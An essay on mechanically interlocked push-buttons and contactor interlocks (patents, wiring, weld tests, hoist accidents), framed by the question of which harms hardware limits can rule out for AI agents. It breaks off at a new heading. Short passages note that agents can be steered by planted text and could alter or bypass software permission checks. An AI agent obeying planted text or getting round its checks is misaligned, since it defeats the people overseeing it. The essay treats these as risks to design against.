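# Mechanically interlocked push-buttons and hardware limits on AI agents

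## What an interlock does and why AI agents raise the question

Mechanically interlocked push-buttons are two or more buttons linked by a mechanism so that operating one blocks or cancels the others. Machine builders use them where two commands must never be active at the same time, typically to control a motor that can turn both ways. A hoist motor, for example, raises the load when it turns forward and lowers it when it turns in reverse, and the operator controls it from a small hand-held box with a button for each direction. Pressing forward and reverse together can wreck the equipment. Schneider Electric's *Type BW Pendant Stations*, a catalogue page for boxes of this kind, lists "Forward-Reverse" and "Up-Down" models with a mechanical interlock and a "Start-Stop" model without one. In the usual circuit, pressing start and stop together does no harm because the stop button breaks the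 path that the start button would complete.

### How two buttons can short-circuit a supply

Most large industrial motors run on a three-phase supply, which has three live wires, L1, L2 and L3. The voltage on each wire rises and falls at the same frequency, but the peaks come a third of a cycle apart. Inside the motor, this sequence of peaks produces a rotating magnetic field that pulls the rotor around. Swapping any two of the wires reverses the sequence, which makes the motor turn the other way.

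Two contactors do the swapping. A contactor is an electrically operated switch that connects a motor or other heavy load to its supply. A small current through a coil creates a magnetic field, which pulls in a moving part (the armature) that closes the heavy contacts. *Mechanical contactor* (1984), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, specifies that the device has "only one position of rest". In an ordinary motor starter that position is open, so the motor stops if the coil current fails. The operator's handheld buttons switch only the coil current.

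Eaton's *Basic Wiring for Motor Control* (2007), a refresher course for people who modify the company's motor starters, shows the connections. The forward contactor connects L1, L2 and L3 to the motor terminals T1, T2 and T3, in that order. The reverse contactor connects L1 to T3, L2 to T2 and L3 to T1. If both contactors close at once, they create a short circuit between two live wires, L1 and L3, at both T1 and T3. L2 is not shorted because both contactors connect it to T2.

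The current bypasses the motor, so almost nothing limits it. On a 480-volt supply, a path with a resistance of 0.05 ohm would carry 9,600 amperes (480 divided by 0.05) until something opened or burned. CircuitBread's *Permissive and Interlock Circuits*, a textbook chapter by Tony Kuphaldt, describes the same short circuit with a different pair of wires swapped.

| Forward contactor | Reverse contactor | Result |
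|---|---|---|
| open | open | motor off |
| closed | open | motor turns forward |
| open | closed | motor turns in reverse |
| closed | closed | two supply wires joined: short circuit |

*Reversing Motor Contactors*, an article from a contactor seller, lists the likely damage as a tripped breaker or blown fuse, severe arcing, and burned contacts or conductors. A seller has some reason to stress the danger, but the wiring diagram implies much the same damage. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires builders to interlock reversing contactors so that "in normal service no short-circuit can occur when switching".

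### Contacts, interlocks and mutual exclusion

A make contact closes when the device that carries it operates, and a break contact opens. Wiring diagrams usually label them "normally open" and "normally closed", where "normally" means with no power applied or the button not pressed. Electropedia's *make contact (for elementary relays)* (2002) and *break contact (for elementary relays)* (2002) give the formal definitions for relays, which are small electrically operated switches used in control circuits.

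An interlock is any arrangement that prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. Electropedia's entry *interlocking device* (1984) defines it more narrowly for switchgear, as a device that makes the operation of one switch depend on the position or operation of other equipment. Kuphaldt uses the word only for arrangements that prevent incompatible actions and calls a contact that waits for safe conditions a "permissive", though both are interlocks in the broad sense. In his example of a permissive, the burners of a large furnace start only when a string of switches has closed, including those for fuel pressure, air flow, the exhaust damper and the access door.

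Mutual exclusion is a kind of interlock that lets each of two commands or states be active only when the other is off. On the hoist, it rules out the last row of the table and allows the other three.

### Mechanism, wiring or program

A designer can put that rule in any of three places.

The first is mechanical. A lever between the armatures of the two contactors stops one from closing while the other is closed, or a linkage between the push-buttons stops anyone from pressing both at once. Neither needs electric current to work.

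The second is the wiring. Each contactor has a small auxiliary break contact, which the electrician wires in series with the opposite contactor's coil. Electropedia's *electrical interlocks* (2017) describes the general form as auxiliary contacts that are operated by the apparatus under control and act back on the control circuit. In Eaton's circuit, the operator presses "forward" and current reaches the forward coil. The forward contactor pulls in, and its auxiliary make contact closes and keeps the coil supplied after the operator lets go of the button. Its break contact opens and cuts the path to the reverse coil. Pressing "reverse" now does nothing until the operator has pressed "stop", which releases the forward contactor and lets its break contact close again.

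The electrical interlock leaves a small gap. If someone presses both buttons at the same instant, both break contacts are still closed and both coils begin to pull. The mechanical lever covers that case, which is one reason builders often fit both interlocks. Kuphaldt sees no good reason to omit the electrical interlock even where there is a lever, because it adds so little to the circuit. ABB's *Reversing Contactors Open Type* describes a factory-assembled pair of contactors with the mechanical interlock and auxiliary break contacts already fitted. The customer wires the control circuit, so the electrical interlock depends on that wiring.

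The third place to put an interlock is in a program. Many machines now run from a small industrial computer that reads the buttons and energises the coils, and a line of code can block "reverse" while "forward" is on. This needs no extra parts, and an engineer can change it in a minute, even from another building. That ease of change is also a worry, because the rule holds only while the program runs correctly and nobody has altered it. The lever and the break contact don't depend on the program.

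### From signal levers to radio buttons

The idea comes from the railways. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, railways first gathered the levers for scattered switches (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) in one place to cut the cost of having signalmen walk between them. Bisset and Peterson, in *On the Matter of "L" Interlockings*, date the first central lever installation for signals to 1843, on the London & Croydon line. Nothing in it tied the signals to the switches, so a signalman could still set up conflicting routes. John Saxby patented a mechanical remedy in June 1856. The Science Museum Group's quarter-scale *Model of Chambers' Signal Interlocking Frame* shows a rival design, patented in 1860, that prevents the signalman from lowering two conflicting signals together. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* empowered the British Board of Trade to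 order railway companies to interlock their switches and signals.

Electric motors brought the problem into workshops, where the two commands sat a thumb's width apart on a push-button station. Linked buttons reached the general public through the car radio, where pushing in the button for one preset station made the previous one pop out. Software designers copied the behaviour and the name in the on-screen "radio button", a group of small circles where the user can fill only one. On a screen, a program instead of a lever clears the old choice when the user makes a new one. Railway signalling made a similar change, from steel bars to relay circuits and, from the 1980s, to software on special-purpose processors.

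### Learned controllers and AI agents

A program for the hoist reads two buttons and controls two coils. An inspector can go through its few lines and check all four button combinations in an afternoon. This kind of checking doesn't work when nobody wrote the rules.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, not from handwritten rules. Its designers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, run it on recorded examples or simulated trials, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the outputs score well. The resulting controller may handle a robot arm better than any handwritten program, but it contains no line that an inspector could read as "never reverse while forward is on". If it does avoid switching on forward and reverse together, it does so because its numbers happen to combine that way on the inputs that someone has tried.

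An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions through software tools or machines. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text. Surrounding software gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model's output specifies which tool to run and with what inputs, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A tool might send an email, delete a file, run a program or, in a warehouse, start a hoist.

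Such systems have too many possible inputs to test them all in advance. Suppose a learned controller monitors the hoist through a crude black-and-white camera, 100 pixels by 100, with 256 shades of grey. The number of possible pictures is 256 to the power of 10,000, which has more than 24,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these and hope the controller behaves similarly on the rest. Researchers can prove narrowly stated properties of small trained functions, but the proofs quickly get harder as the functions grow.

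Agents make matters worse in three ways. They read text from web pages or incoming mail while they work, and any of it can change their next action, including text that an attacker planted. Two runs of the same task can differ because the software commonly picks each word partly at random. And when a developer switches to a newer model, the old test results are for a system that is no longer running.

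The usual safeguard is a permission check, a software step that decides whether a requested action may run. The decision may come from a person who clicks "approve", from a fixed rule such as a list of allowed commands, or from another model. There are field measurements of how well these checks work. Whatever the rates, a permission check is like the line of code in the hoist program: it protects only as long as the software around it works as intended and nobody, including the agent, alters or bypasses it.

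A lever between two contactors works the same way whatever program energises the coils, so nobody has to verify the program to know what the lever will do. When one contactor is closed, the lever blocks the other, even if the command to close it comes from a bug or an intruder.

However, an interlock limits a software controller only if it sits between the software and whatever does the damage. A link between two push-buttons restrains someone pressing them, but it doesn't affect a program that energises the coils through its own output terminals. The lever between the armatures still works against the program, and so do the break contacts if the program's outputs feed the coils through them.

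### The question

Which harmful actions can a hardware exclusion rule out whatever the software does, and which can it not?

"Whatever the software does" must cover every possible sequence of commands, including those no tester tried and those an attacker chose. "Rule out" means making the forbidden state impossible, rather than just rare, while the hardware is intact. "Hardware exclusion" means mutual exclusion that physical parts enforce and no program can rewrite.

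On the hoist, a lever can prevent both contactors from being closed at once. It can't prevent the load from being lowered onto somebody's foot, because that requires only the reverse contactor to be closed by itself, which the machine needs every day. It is unclear whether an agent's harmful actions mostly resemble the first case or the second. It is even less clear for an agent that works only on a computer, since someone would first have to find the physical line that a deleted file or a leaked document depends on.

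The phrase "while the hardware is intact" also matters because official texts differ on when an interlock must work. Electropedia's *type of interlock*, an entry about switching between two power sources, describes interlocking as preventing simultaneous closure "under all conditions". *EN 60204-1* requires this only in "normal service". *Reversing Motor Contactors* lists conditions beyond normal service: a wiring error, a defeated interlock and a contact welded shut. It adds that some faults appear only during rapid changes of direction. This should concern anyone who relies on a lever to restrain a program, because a program that cannot close both contactors at once may still be able to switch back and forth between them all day.

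The evidence comes from several fields and varies in strength. Manufacturers' designs document how the linkages work, and laboratories have tested whether contacts open when they must. Computer scientists have worked out what mutual exclusion can guarantee in principle. Accident reports and surveys cover how people behave around interlocks, especially how often they disable them. Security researchers have attacked traffic signals that have a conflict monitor, a separate unit that watches the controller's outputs and forces a safe state when it detects a forbidden combination. Engineers have run learned controllers behind fixed limits, and others have measured permission checks on AI agents in daily use. There are also designs for hardware limits on the computers that agents run on, though designs are weaker evidence than tests.

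## How linked push-buttons block each other

Patents and catalogues are the main record of how these linkages work. A patent shows how the inventor intended each part to be shaped and to move, but finding out how often the parts jam or wear out requires tests.

### A lever under the other button

In July 1940 George Meuer of Milwaukee applied for a patent on a hand-held hoist control with two linked buttons, and he assigned the patent to the electrical manufacturer Cutler-Hammer. The patent, *Operating mechanisms for electric switches* (Meuer, 1942), describes three versions of the link.

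In the simplest, a coil spring pushes each button outward, and a metal bracket behind the button moves in and out with it. Each button works a snap switch, whose contacts jump closed once a small pivoted lever has tipped far enough. One of the two levers has an end that reaches across to the other button. If that lever belongs to the "forward" button, this is what happens when the operator presses "forward":

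1. The button moves in and tips its lever.
2. The end of the lever swings against the bracket behind the "reverse" button.
3. The forward contacts snap closed and the hoist starts.
4. If someone now pushes "reverse", its bracket presses on the end of the lever, and the button stops before its own contacts close.
5. When the operator lets go of "forward", the spring pushes it out, the lever tips back and "reverse" is free again.

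The same lever also blocks "forward" if the operator presses "reverse" first. The bracket on "reverse" moves into the space where the lever would have to swing. The lever can't tip, so "forward" can't go in far enough to close its contacts.

Both buttons can still move a little at the same time. Meuer requires only that they can't both travel far enough to close their contacts, which is enough for the motor. For example (the numbers are not Meuer's), suppose a switch closes after 4 millimetres of travel, and the link lets the two buttons sink by 6 millimetres in total. One button can reach 4 millimetres, but both can't, because that would take 8. In general, if the contacts close at a travel of *c* and the link allows a combined travel of *s*, each button works by itself when *s* is at least *c*, and the two can't close their contacts together when *s* is less than 2*c*. If wear or a bent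 arm increased the total from 6 millimetres to 8, both contacts could close at once, and an operator who pressed one button at a time wouldn't notice the change.

For heavier currents, Meuer used a separate flat lever that turns on a rivet between the two buttons. Each end of the lever bends up into a tab. At rest, a leaf spring holds one tab under the "forward" button and keeps the other clear of "reverse". The tab under "forward" has a sloping edge, known as a cam. As "forward" goes in, it slides down the slope and pushes the tab sideways, which turns the lever. The other tab then moves under "reverse", whose flat underside can't push it away. When the operator releases "forward", the spring turns the lever back. If the operator presses "reverse" first, that button blocks the far tab, so the lever can't turn and "forward" gets stuck on the slope.

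The remaining version has a stamped metal bar that rocks under the two buttons like a seesaw, so pushing one end down lifts the other against the opposite button. Meuer rated its switches at 15 amperes and 250 volts, which is enough for a small motor. It seems such a control could switch the hoist motor directly, with no contactor in between, which would put the link where the short circuit would occur.

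Later designs used the same principle with fewer parts. *Interlock pushbutton assembly* (Sullivan, 1983) replaced the turning lever with a short plunger that slides sideways between two buttons. The plunger has one conical end and one flat end. Pressing the button above the cone pushes the plunger under the shoulder of the other button, which then can't be pressed. If the operator presses the other button first, its body blocks the flat end, so the plunger can't move and the cone stops the button above it from going down.

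The exclusion doesn't depend on the plunger's return spring, because the plunger is too long to fit between the buttons when both are pressed in. If the spring broke, the plunger could stay on the wrong side and block one button. The machine would then lose one direction, but it still couldn't receive both commands. This conclusion comes from the geometry, and Sullivan reports no test of it.

Some motors had hand-operated power switches instead of buttons. *Reversing line starter* (De Loache, 1941) describes a design for textile workers, who wound thread onto spools and often had to unwind it. An operator in a hurry might turn on the reverse switch before turning off the forward one. De Loache fitted a sliding shaft between the two switch handles. One end rests against the side of the handle that is on, and the other end lies over the handle that is off and locks it. To go from forward to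 reverse, the operator has to turn off the forward switch, slide the shaft across and turn on the reverse switch. A spring slides the shaft back for the return to forward.

### First press, last press or neither

All these designs use a blocking linkage, which gives priority to whichever command came first. Pressing the second button has no effect until the operator releases the first or, if the first one latches, cancels it.

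In a cancelling linkage, the last press takes effect instead. Meuer's *Operating mechanism for electric switches* (1942), a separate patent whose title is one letter shorter, contains both kinds, which differ only slightly. It has three buttons in a row, which might be labelled "Slow", "Stop" and "Fast" on a two-speed motor. A rigid lever joins the two end buttons, so one must rise as the other goes in. In the blocking version, a pin in the stop button catches in a slot in the lever and latches whichever end button is in. The other end button can't move until the operator presses "Stop".

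For the cancelling version, Meuer left out the slot and fitted weaker springs. A pressed button stays in without a latch, and pressing the opposite button tips the lever and pushes the first one out. "Stop" still returns the lever to the middle. The switch underneath also can't make both connections at once, because its single set of moving contacts tilts to one end or the other.

Meuer saw an advantage in the cancelling version because it let the operator reverse or brake a motor by "plugging", which means applying reverse power while the motor is still turning forward. Plugging is hard on the equipment. *Reversing Motor Contactors* recommends a delay, or a check that the shaft has stopped, for machines that change direction often. A cancelling linkage allows only one active command at a time, but it does not limit how quickly one command can follow another.

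The distinction can also depend on how hard the operator holds a button down. *Pushbutton interlock* (Johnston, Layciak and Colista, 1985) describes a single rotating piece between two buttons. Pressing one button turns the piece under the other and blocks it. The piece can also force the opposite button outward. If two people pushed both buttons at once, the piece would presumably turn towards the weaker push.

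The remaining arrangement links the buttons by wiring alone, with no physical contact between them. Each button has a make contact and a break contact. The supply for the forward coil runs through the make contact of "forward" and then the break contact of "reverse". The reverse coil is wired the same way, with the buttons swapped. In this cross-wired circuit, both buttons can be pressed fully, but then neither coil receives current.

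Suppose the operator is holding "forward" and then pushes "reverse". With a blocking linkage, "reverse" doesn't go in and the motor keeps running forward. With a cancelling linkage, "forward" pops out and the motor reverses. With cross-wired buttons, the motor loses power.

### The cross-wired circuit and break-before-make

The circuit has four possible inputs:

| Forward button | Reverse button | Forward coil | Reverse coil |
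|---|---|---|---|
| out | out | off | off |
| in | out | on | off |
| out | in | off | on |
| in | in | off | off |

Let *f* be true when the forward button is in, and *r* be true when the reverse button is in. The forward coil is on when "*f* and not *r*" is true, and the reverse coil is on when "*r* and not *f*" is true. Both coils could be on only if *f* were true and false at the same time, so the circuit can't energise both, whichever buttons are pressed.

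This proof assumes that a button's break contact is always in the opposite state to its make contact, but real contacts take time to move. In a break-before-make switch, the moving part leaves the break contact before it reaches the make contact, so for a moment neither is closed. That is harmless here, because an open contact can only turn a coil off. In a make-before-break switch, both contacts are closed for a moment. If two such buttons were pressed together, both coils would get current during that overlap.

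*Reversing Motor Contactors* gives an example of how this goes wrong. A packaging machine runs well in automatic mode but occasionally trips its breaker while technicians are setting it up. In manual mode, a forward/reverse selector switch feeds the coils directly, and the designer had relied on that switch to prevent simultaneous forward and reverse commands. If its contacts overlap as someone turns it, or an electrician fitted the wrong contact block, the switch sends both commands at once.

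The table also applies only while somebody is holding the buttons. In a starter that holds its coil in after the operator lets go, the placement of the break contacts matters. In *Mechanical or Electrical Interlock?*, on the engineers' forum Eng-Tips, ThePunisher asked whether cross-wired buttons count as a mechanical interlock, since a finger moves them. Those who answered directly said they don't, because the buttons block each other through their wiring.

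Another poster in the thread recalled a version from a high-school electricity class, with each button's break contact in the holding path of the opposite contactor. Pressing "reverse" drops the forward contactor and then pulls in the reverse one, so when presses are quick and separate, the last one sets the motor's direction. The poster noted that this has the drawback of letting an operator reverse the motor very rapidly. Break contacts on the contactors force the operator to press "stop" before reversing.

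### Buttons exclude commands, contactors exclude states

A button linkage limits what an operator can ask for. What the contactors are doing is a separate matter.

A forward contactor's contacts can weld together when a heavy current melts their surfaces. When the operator lets go of "forward", the button springs out and the linkage allows "reverse", as it should, because nobody is pressing "forward". If the operator then presses "reverse", the reverse coil closes its contactor while the forward contacts are still closed. This short-circuits two supply wires, even though the two buttons were never pressed together. Cross-wired buttons would give the same result.

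Contactors can also close without any command. In a reply in the forum thread, Gunnar Englund described overhead cranes that hit an end stop so hard that the jolt could push both contactors closed.

An interlock between the contactors depends more directly on the circuit's actual state than one between the buttons. *Combination Mechanical and Electrical Interlock Mechanism* (Boysen, Murray and Robinson, 1985), a patent belonging to the controls maker Allen-Bradley, describes a thin plastic box that fits between the forward and reverse contactors. The box contains two pivoted arms, each with a curved projection. When the reverse contactor closes, its moving part pushes down a steel pin on one arm, which turns the arm and moves its projection into the other arm's path. The forward contactor then can't close, because its own pin can't move down.

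Each arm also carries a break contact in the circuit of the opposite coil, so one movement operates both the mechanical and the electrical interlock. The inventors mainly wanted to save space, since builders pack many starters into one cabinet. They made the housing transparent so the installer could see whether the arms and contacts moved together.

If the pin on the reverse arm broke, the reverse contactor could close without turning the arm. The forward contactor would then be mechanically free to close, and the break contact in its coil circuit would still be closed. Because the two protections share the arm's movement, one broken part would remove both when the reverse contactor closes first. (This is inferred from the drawings; the inventors don't discuss it.) *EN 60204-1* recommends diversity, meaning a combination of different working principles, to reduce the chance that faults lead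 to a hazard. It suggests pairing electrical parts with mechanical, hydraulic or pneumatic ones. The Allen-Bradley box combines electrical and mechanical protection, but both depend on the same pin.

Even at the contactor, the interlock follows the position of the moving part, not the state of the contact surfaces. *Reversing Motor Contactors* describes a pump starter that trips on reversal although both interlocks seem to be in order. With the power off, a technician finds one of the three forward contacts still welded closed, although the coil and armature have released. Englund wrote that a weld can leave a contactor "stuck in a partly ON state", where the auxiliary contacts become unreliable and a mechanical interlock "*may*" still work. *EN 60204-1* lists mirror contacts among the remedies. These are auxiliary break contacts built so that they can't be closed while any main contact is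 closed, and their value depends on how well they pass weld tests.

Break contacts on the contactors stop only the commands whose wires run through them. *Reversing Motor Contactors* lists a fault in which a hoist works correctly from its local buttons but blows a fuse when someone uses the remote station. The usual cause is a remote switch or computer output wired to the coil side of the break contact, so its current bypasses the interlock. A lever between the contactors works however they are wired.

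### Two hoist accidents from a forum

Two anecdotes in ThePunisher's thread show how the designs differ in practice. Both come from one poster, who signs as Bill and gives no dates or records.

The first case concerns a small electric winch that lifted large band-saw blades to the filing room at a sawmill. Its pull ropes had been replaced with two contactors on the wall and two buttons on the end of a cable. No purpose-built reversing pair was available, so the contactors had break contacts but no mechanical lever. One day the control fell and both buttons hit the floor together. Both coils got current, and the contactors built up enough momentum to cause a short circuit before the break contacts could stop them. Bill didn't believe this was possible, and caused a second short circuit while trying to prove it.

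A purely electrical interlock can fail when both buttons are pressed at once, because its lockout takes time to act. Near-simultaneous requests cause the same problem in any system with such a delay.

Bill doesn't compare the three button designs on this winch, so what follows is inference. A blocking linkage would have let at most one button go in far enough to close its contacts, so the winch might have jerked one way, but without a short circuit. Meuer's cancelling lever would also have kept one button out, but the other could have stayed in, leaving the winch running with nobody at the control. With cross-wired buttons and break-before-make contacts, neither coil would have received current once both buttons were in. If one button had gone in slightly before the other, its contactor might have begun to close, but the second button would have cut its current.

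The linkages would also have needed to survive the fall. Johnston and colleagues write that a heavy blocking part makes the buttons sluggish, but a light one may break under "an enthusiastic operator". Hitting a concrete floor would probably strain the part more than an operator would.

In the second story, truck drivers used an overhead hoist to load logging trailers. Its contactors had both a mechanical and an electrical interlock. On a cold day, a driver finished loading, dropped the control in the snow and drove off. Some snow stuck to the control because his hands had warmed it. The next driver held the "down" button for some time to lower the hook, and the heat of his hand melted the snow. The water ran further into the button and froze, so the button stayed in when he let go. The line kept running out until the drum was empty, then wound back on in the opposite direction, raising the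 hook until it jammed at the top. Bill reports "a lot of damage".

Both interlocks on the contactors were presumably working the whole time, because they allow one contactor to be closed and only one was. They may have made things worse. If the driver pressed "up", the open break contact on the "down" contactor would have kept that command from reaching the "up" contactor's coil.

The three button designs would probably have behaved quite differently here, though this is again mostly inference. A blocking linkage would have been the worst choice, because the frozen "down" button would have counted as the first press and kept the driver from pushing "up" at all. With a cancelling linkage, pushing "up" would have forced the "down" button outward, and a hard enough push might have broken the ice. If the ice had held, "up" wouldn't have moved either.

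Bill says the repair was to cross-wire the buttons so that "up" could stop downward movement and "down" could stop upward movement. The driver could then halt the hook without freeing the frozen "down" button, because pressing "up" breaks the circuit to the "down" coil. However, the hoist would start down again as soon as he let go of "up", unless someone had cut the power or thawed the button.

So the blocking linkage would have been enough for the winch, but it would not have helped with the hoist, because Bill's second accident came from a single ordinary command that lasted too long, with no conflicting command to block. *EN 60204-1* covers this case with a separate rule that stop functions must override the related start functions. A program that kept lowering the hook would get past every mutual exclusion, as the ice did.

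### What builders buy now

Today the interlock is usually at the contactors. According to one reply in the thread, the older American JIC standards for machine wiring required both a mechanical and an electrical interlock on reversing starters, with the mechanical one preferably between the contactors. Some small contactors had no room for it, so the standards allowed a link between the buttons instead, and manufacturers sold pairs in which pressing one button popped the other out. The poster considers this "never as inherently safe". Linked buttons became a special order once manufacturers had redesigned their contactors to accept a lever.

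That is one engineer's recollection, but catalogue listings are consistent with it. Rockwell Automation still lists a mechanically interlocked pair for control panels, as a non-stocked item. Its minimum mechanical life is 200,000 operations, compared with a million for the electrical contacts behind it at full load. At 200 operations a day, it would reach its rated mechanical life after 1,000 working days, or about four years. Rockwell Automation's *800T Mechanically Interlocked Maintained* shows another version, with a green and a red button that each stay in after the operator lets go.

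The main reason for the change is probably that a lever between contactors acts on states, whatever the source of the command.

Linked buttons have survived on hand-held hoist controls. Schneider Electric's catalogue of two-button stations includes them, and the Yale manual for its Series 800 electric hoists describes a built-in interlock that prevents opposing buttons from being pressed together. McMaster-Carr's *Choosing an Electrical Switch* lists hand-held controls with a mechanical interlock, and another style that the buyer can wire to keep both buttons from operating at once. The buttons for both directions sit under one hand, and people drop the controls. Some controls also switch the motor directly, as Meuer's seems to have done. Giovenzana's *P02 Pendant control station* comes in a direct-control version for motors up to 1 kilowatt. If there is no contactor, the interlock has to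 be in the buttons.

Contactor interlocks are sold as simple accessories. In Schneider Electric's *Mechanical Interlocks*, the smaller models have two pins that reach through the baseplate and engage the moving contact carriers, and the larger ones use cams. They lock at the beginning of the stroke, so a blocked contactor should stop well before its contacts can touch.

The same page warns that if a technician adds a pole to the right side of certain three-pole reversing pairs, the existing interlock doesn't cover that pole against the left-hand contactor. Adding a pole on the left requires a new interlock. Stanion's *SQD LAD4CM LC1D40A-D65A MECHANICAL INTERLOCK*, a distributor's page for another Schneider part, says the part comes "without electrical interlocking", so the buyer has to provide the break contacts and wiring separately.

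*Reversing Motor Contactors* recommends fitting both kinds of interlock and describes a case where the mechanical one is missing. A technician replaces a conveyor's contactors with new ones that fit the panel but not the old mechanical interlock. The conveyor seems fine when tested forward and then in reverse. It trips only when an operator calls for reverse before the forward contactor has fully released. A timer would make this rarer, but the article firmly recommends a compatible interlock. Checking the interlock takes a minute. The technician switches off the motor power, pushes one armature in by hand, and tries to push in the other.

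## Laboratory tests of contacts that must open

Pushing the armatures in by hand shows whether both contactors can close together, but not whether the contacts behind a released armature have opened. Contacts sometimes stick, and two standards describe how to test for this.

### How contacts weld

As two live contacts approach each other, a spark jumps the narrowing gap and starts an arc, which burns until the surfaces meet. According to *Mirror contacts*, an article by the contactor maker Schaltbau, the arc usually burns away any dust or dirt between the contacts, but it may also melt some of their metal. If it does, the contacts close on the molten metal, which hardens and joins them. How firmly they stick depends on how much metal melted. A short circuit can also weld contacts that are already closed.

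In an ordinary contactor, the coil pulls the contacts together and a spring separates them when the coil current stops. The spring has a fixed strength, so if the contacts have welded together and the weld is stronger than the spring, they stay closed however often the coil switches off.

A push-button can have the same weakness. If a stop button relies on a spring to separate its contacts, the button may go all the way in while a welded contact stays closed. The operator feels nothing unusual, and the motor keeps running.

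### Positive opening

Positive opening means that the actuator, the part a person presses, forces the contacts apart through rigid parts. Springs may still return the button or snap the contacts over, but none may lie between the actuator and the moving contacts during the part of the travel that separates the contacts. The definition comes from Annex K of IEC 60947-5-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electromechanical control devices, where the term is "direct opening action". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Low-Voltage Switchgear and Controlgear* (2008) reprints the standard's 2003 edition.

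The manufacturer has to publish how far the actuator must move and how much force that takes. A shorter or lighter press may not open the contact.

In the main strength test, the tester applies a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram, to the closed break contact, then pushes the actuator through its published travel with the manufacturer's stated force, which must be higher than 10 newtons. Finally, the tester applies a 2,500-volt pulse across the open contact. The mechanism must still work, and the gap must withstand the pulse.

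In a second test, the break contact itself closes onto a real short-circuit current three times, while a fuse or breaker of the stated type protects the circuit. The stated force must then open the contact, and the 2,500-volt pulse checks the gap again.

Position switches, which a moving part of the machine operates, also go through a temperature test. They spend eight hours at 70 °C, carry their maximum rated current for ten minutes and then open under the stated force ten times. The tester repeats this at −25 °C without the current.

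The short-circuit test is probably the more realistic of the two strength tests, because the current determines how strong the weld is. The other test substitutes a fixed 10-newton load for the weld, and Annex K contains no evidence that welds in service stay weaker than that. However, if a weld is stronger, a person can push the button harder, and the rigid parts pass the extra force on to the contact until something breaks. Positive opening is therefore useful in emergency-stop buttons, and the current standard for those, IEC (2026), has a separate clause on it.

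### What a weld does to cross-wired buttons

The proof that cross-wired buttons can't energise both coils depends on each button's two contacts always being in opposite states, which isn't true if a contact welds shut.

Going through the cases shows that no single weld can energise both coils. If the make contact of "forward" welds, for example, the forward coil stays on after the operator lets go, but pressing "reverse" still cuts it off before the reverse coil gets current (assuming break-before-make contacts). Two welds can defeat the circuit in three ways:

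| Welded contacts | When both coils get current |
|---|---|
| both break contacts | someone presses both buttons |
| make contact of one button, break contact of the other | someone presses the button with the welded break contact |
| both make contacts | nobody presses anything |

Positive opening prevents the failures in the first two rows, as long as the operator pushes hard enough and the mechanism holds. It doesn't help with the last row, because a make contact in a button like this is opened by a spring when the operator lets go. The first weld would be hard to miss, since the hoist would keep moving after the operator released the button.

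A stop button with positive opening can force open the circuit to a contactor's coil, but the contactor's spring still has to separate the main contacts.

### Mechanically linked contacts

A relay often has several make and break contacts that one armature moves together. In a cheap relay, one contact can weld while the flexible parts around it let the others move. A make contact and a break contact may then be closed at the same time, so a circuit that uses the break contact to check whether the relay has released gives a false result.

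Mechanically linked contacts, also called force-guided contacts, can't be closed together even if one of them welds. Annex L of IEC 60947-5-1 defines the property by a test. For a welded break contact, the steps are:

1. The tester welds or glues the break contact shut at every point where it touches, without changing the distance between the contacts by more than 0.02 millimetres.
2. The tester energises the coil at 110% of its rated voltage, so that the armature pulls against the weld.
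3. While the coil is pulling, the tester applies a 2,500-volt pulse across every make contact. No spark may cross.

To test for a welded make contact, the tester energises the coil at its rated voltage, fixes the make contact shut and switches the coil off. The return force then pushes the armature back, and every break contact must withstand the pulse. Each contact requires a fresh sample, so testing a relay with three make contacts and one break contact takes four samples.

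The pulse checks the gap indirectly. A note in the 2003 edition gives the minimum gap that the pulse ensures as 0.5 millimetres, taken from a table in another part of the standard. The 2016 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Low-Voltage Switchgear and Controlgear* (2023) reprints, gives 0.6 millimetres for the same voltage. The conversion from voltage to distance changed, but the test is no stricter. The 2016 edition also lets the tester hold the contact shut "by any means", not just by welding or gluing it. The other test values above are the same in both editions.

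IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2024) replaced the 2016 edition. It keeps both annexes, and neither is in its list of significant technical changes, so the values have probably stayed the same. The European standards body CENELEC adopted the new edition unchanged, and CENELEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2025) gives countries until 30 April 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

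The annexes are test procedures, so they don't show how many products fail. Buyers mostly depend on the manufacturer for results. Siemens' *Positively driven contact elements of contactor relays and mirror contacts* (2020), a customer support document, reports that every relay with at least one break contact in one Siemens range has had linked contacts since the range was introduced.

### Why push-buttons don't qualify

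According to a note in Annex L, push-buttons "cannot have mechanically linked contact elements" because nothing limits how hard a person presses. IEC (1999), an amendment to an earlier edition, already contains the note.

The phrase "mechanically linked" has two meanings, which is why this looks odd after a section on linked push-buttons. In everyday use, two parts are mechanically linked if a mechanism joins them, as Meuer's lever joins two buttons. In Annex L, the phrase describes contacts inside one device that have to stay apart under a known force. Manufacturers use both meanings. WEG, which makes contactors, describes add-on contact blocks as mechanically linked to the contactor, and a few sentences later uses the phrase for the contacts that carry the Annex L symbol. Circuit diagrams show the Annex L property as a double line joining a filled circle on each linked contact.

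The difference in force matters more than the wording. If a break contact has welded, the weld holds back the carrier it shares with the make contacts. When something tries to close the make contacts, the carrier must not bend so far that they touch. A tester can check that the carrier withstands the pull of a coil at 110% of its rated voltage. There is no equivalent figure for a push-button, which someone might press with a thumb or hit with a fist or a hammer. At some force the carrier bends or snaps, and the make contacts may close.

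So extra force helps a positive-opening contact separate, but it may push mechanically linked contacts into the forbidden state. According to the note in Annex L, safety applications generally use positive opening for push-buttons instead of mechanically linked contacts.

The same limit applies to the linkages in the previous section, although neither annex tests a link between two buttons. A lever between buttons blocks the second command only up to the force that would bend or break it. A lever between contactors is less likely to be forced, because each coil has a limited pull. But a crane that hits its end stop can shake both contactors with a force that doesn't depend on their coils.

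A program that switches a coil through an ordinary output can turn the coil on or off but cannot make it pull harder. The coil's force therefore stays within a limit that a laboratory can test, whatever the program does. This would not hold if the program could also raise the coil's supply voltage, or if it controlled a robot arm that pressed the buttons. A designer who wants the exclusion to hold against any program has to ensure that no program can control how strong the force is.

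### Mirror contacts and the feedback loop

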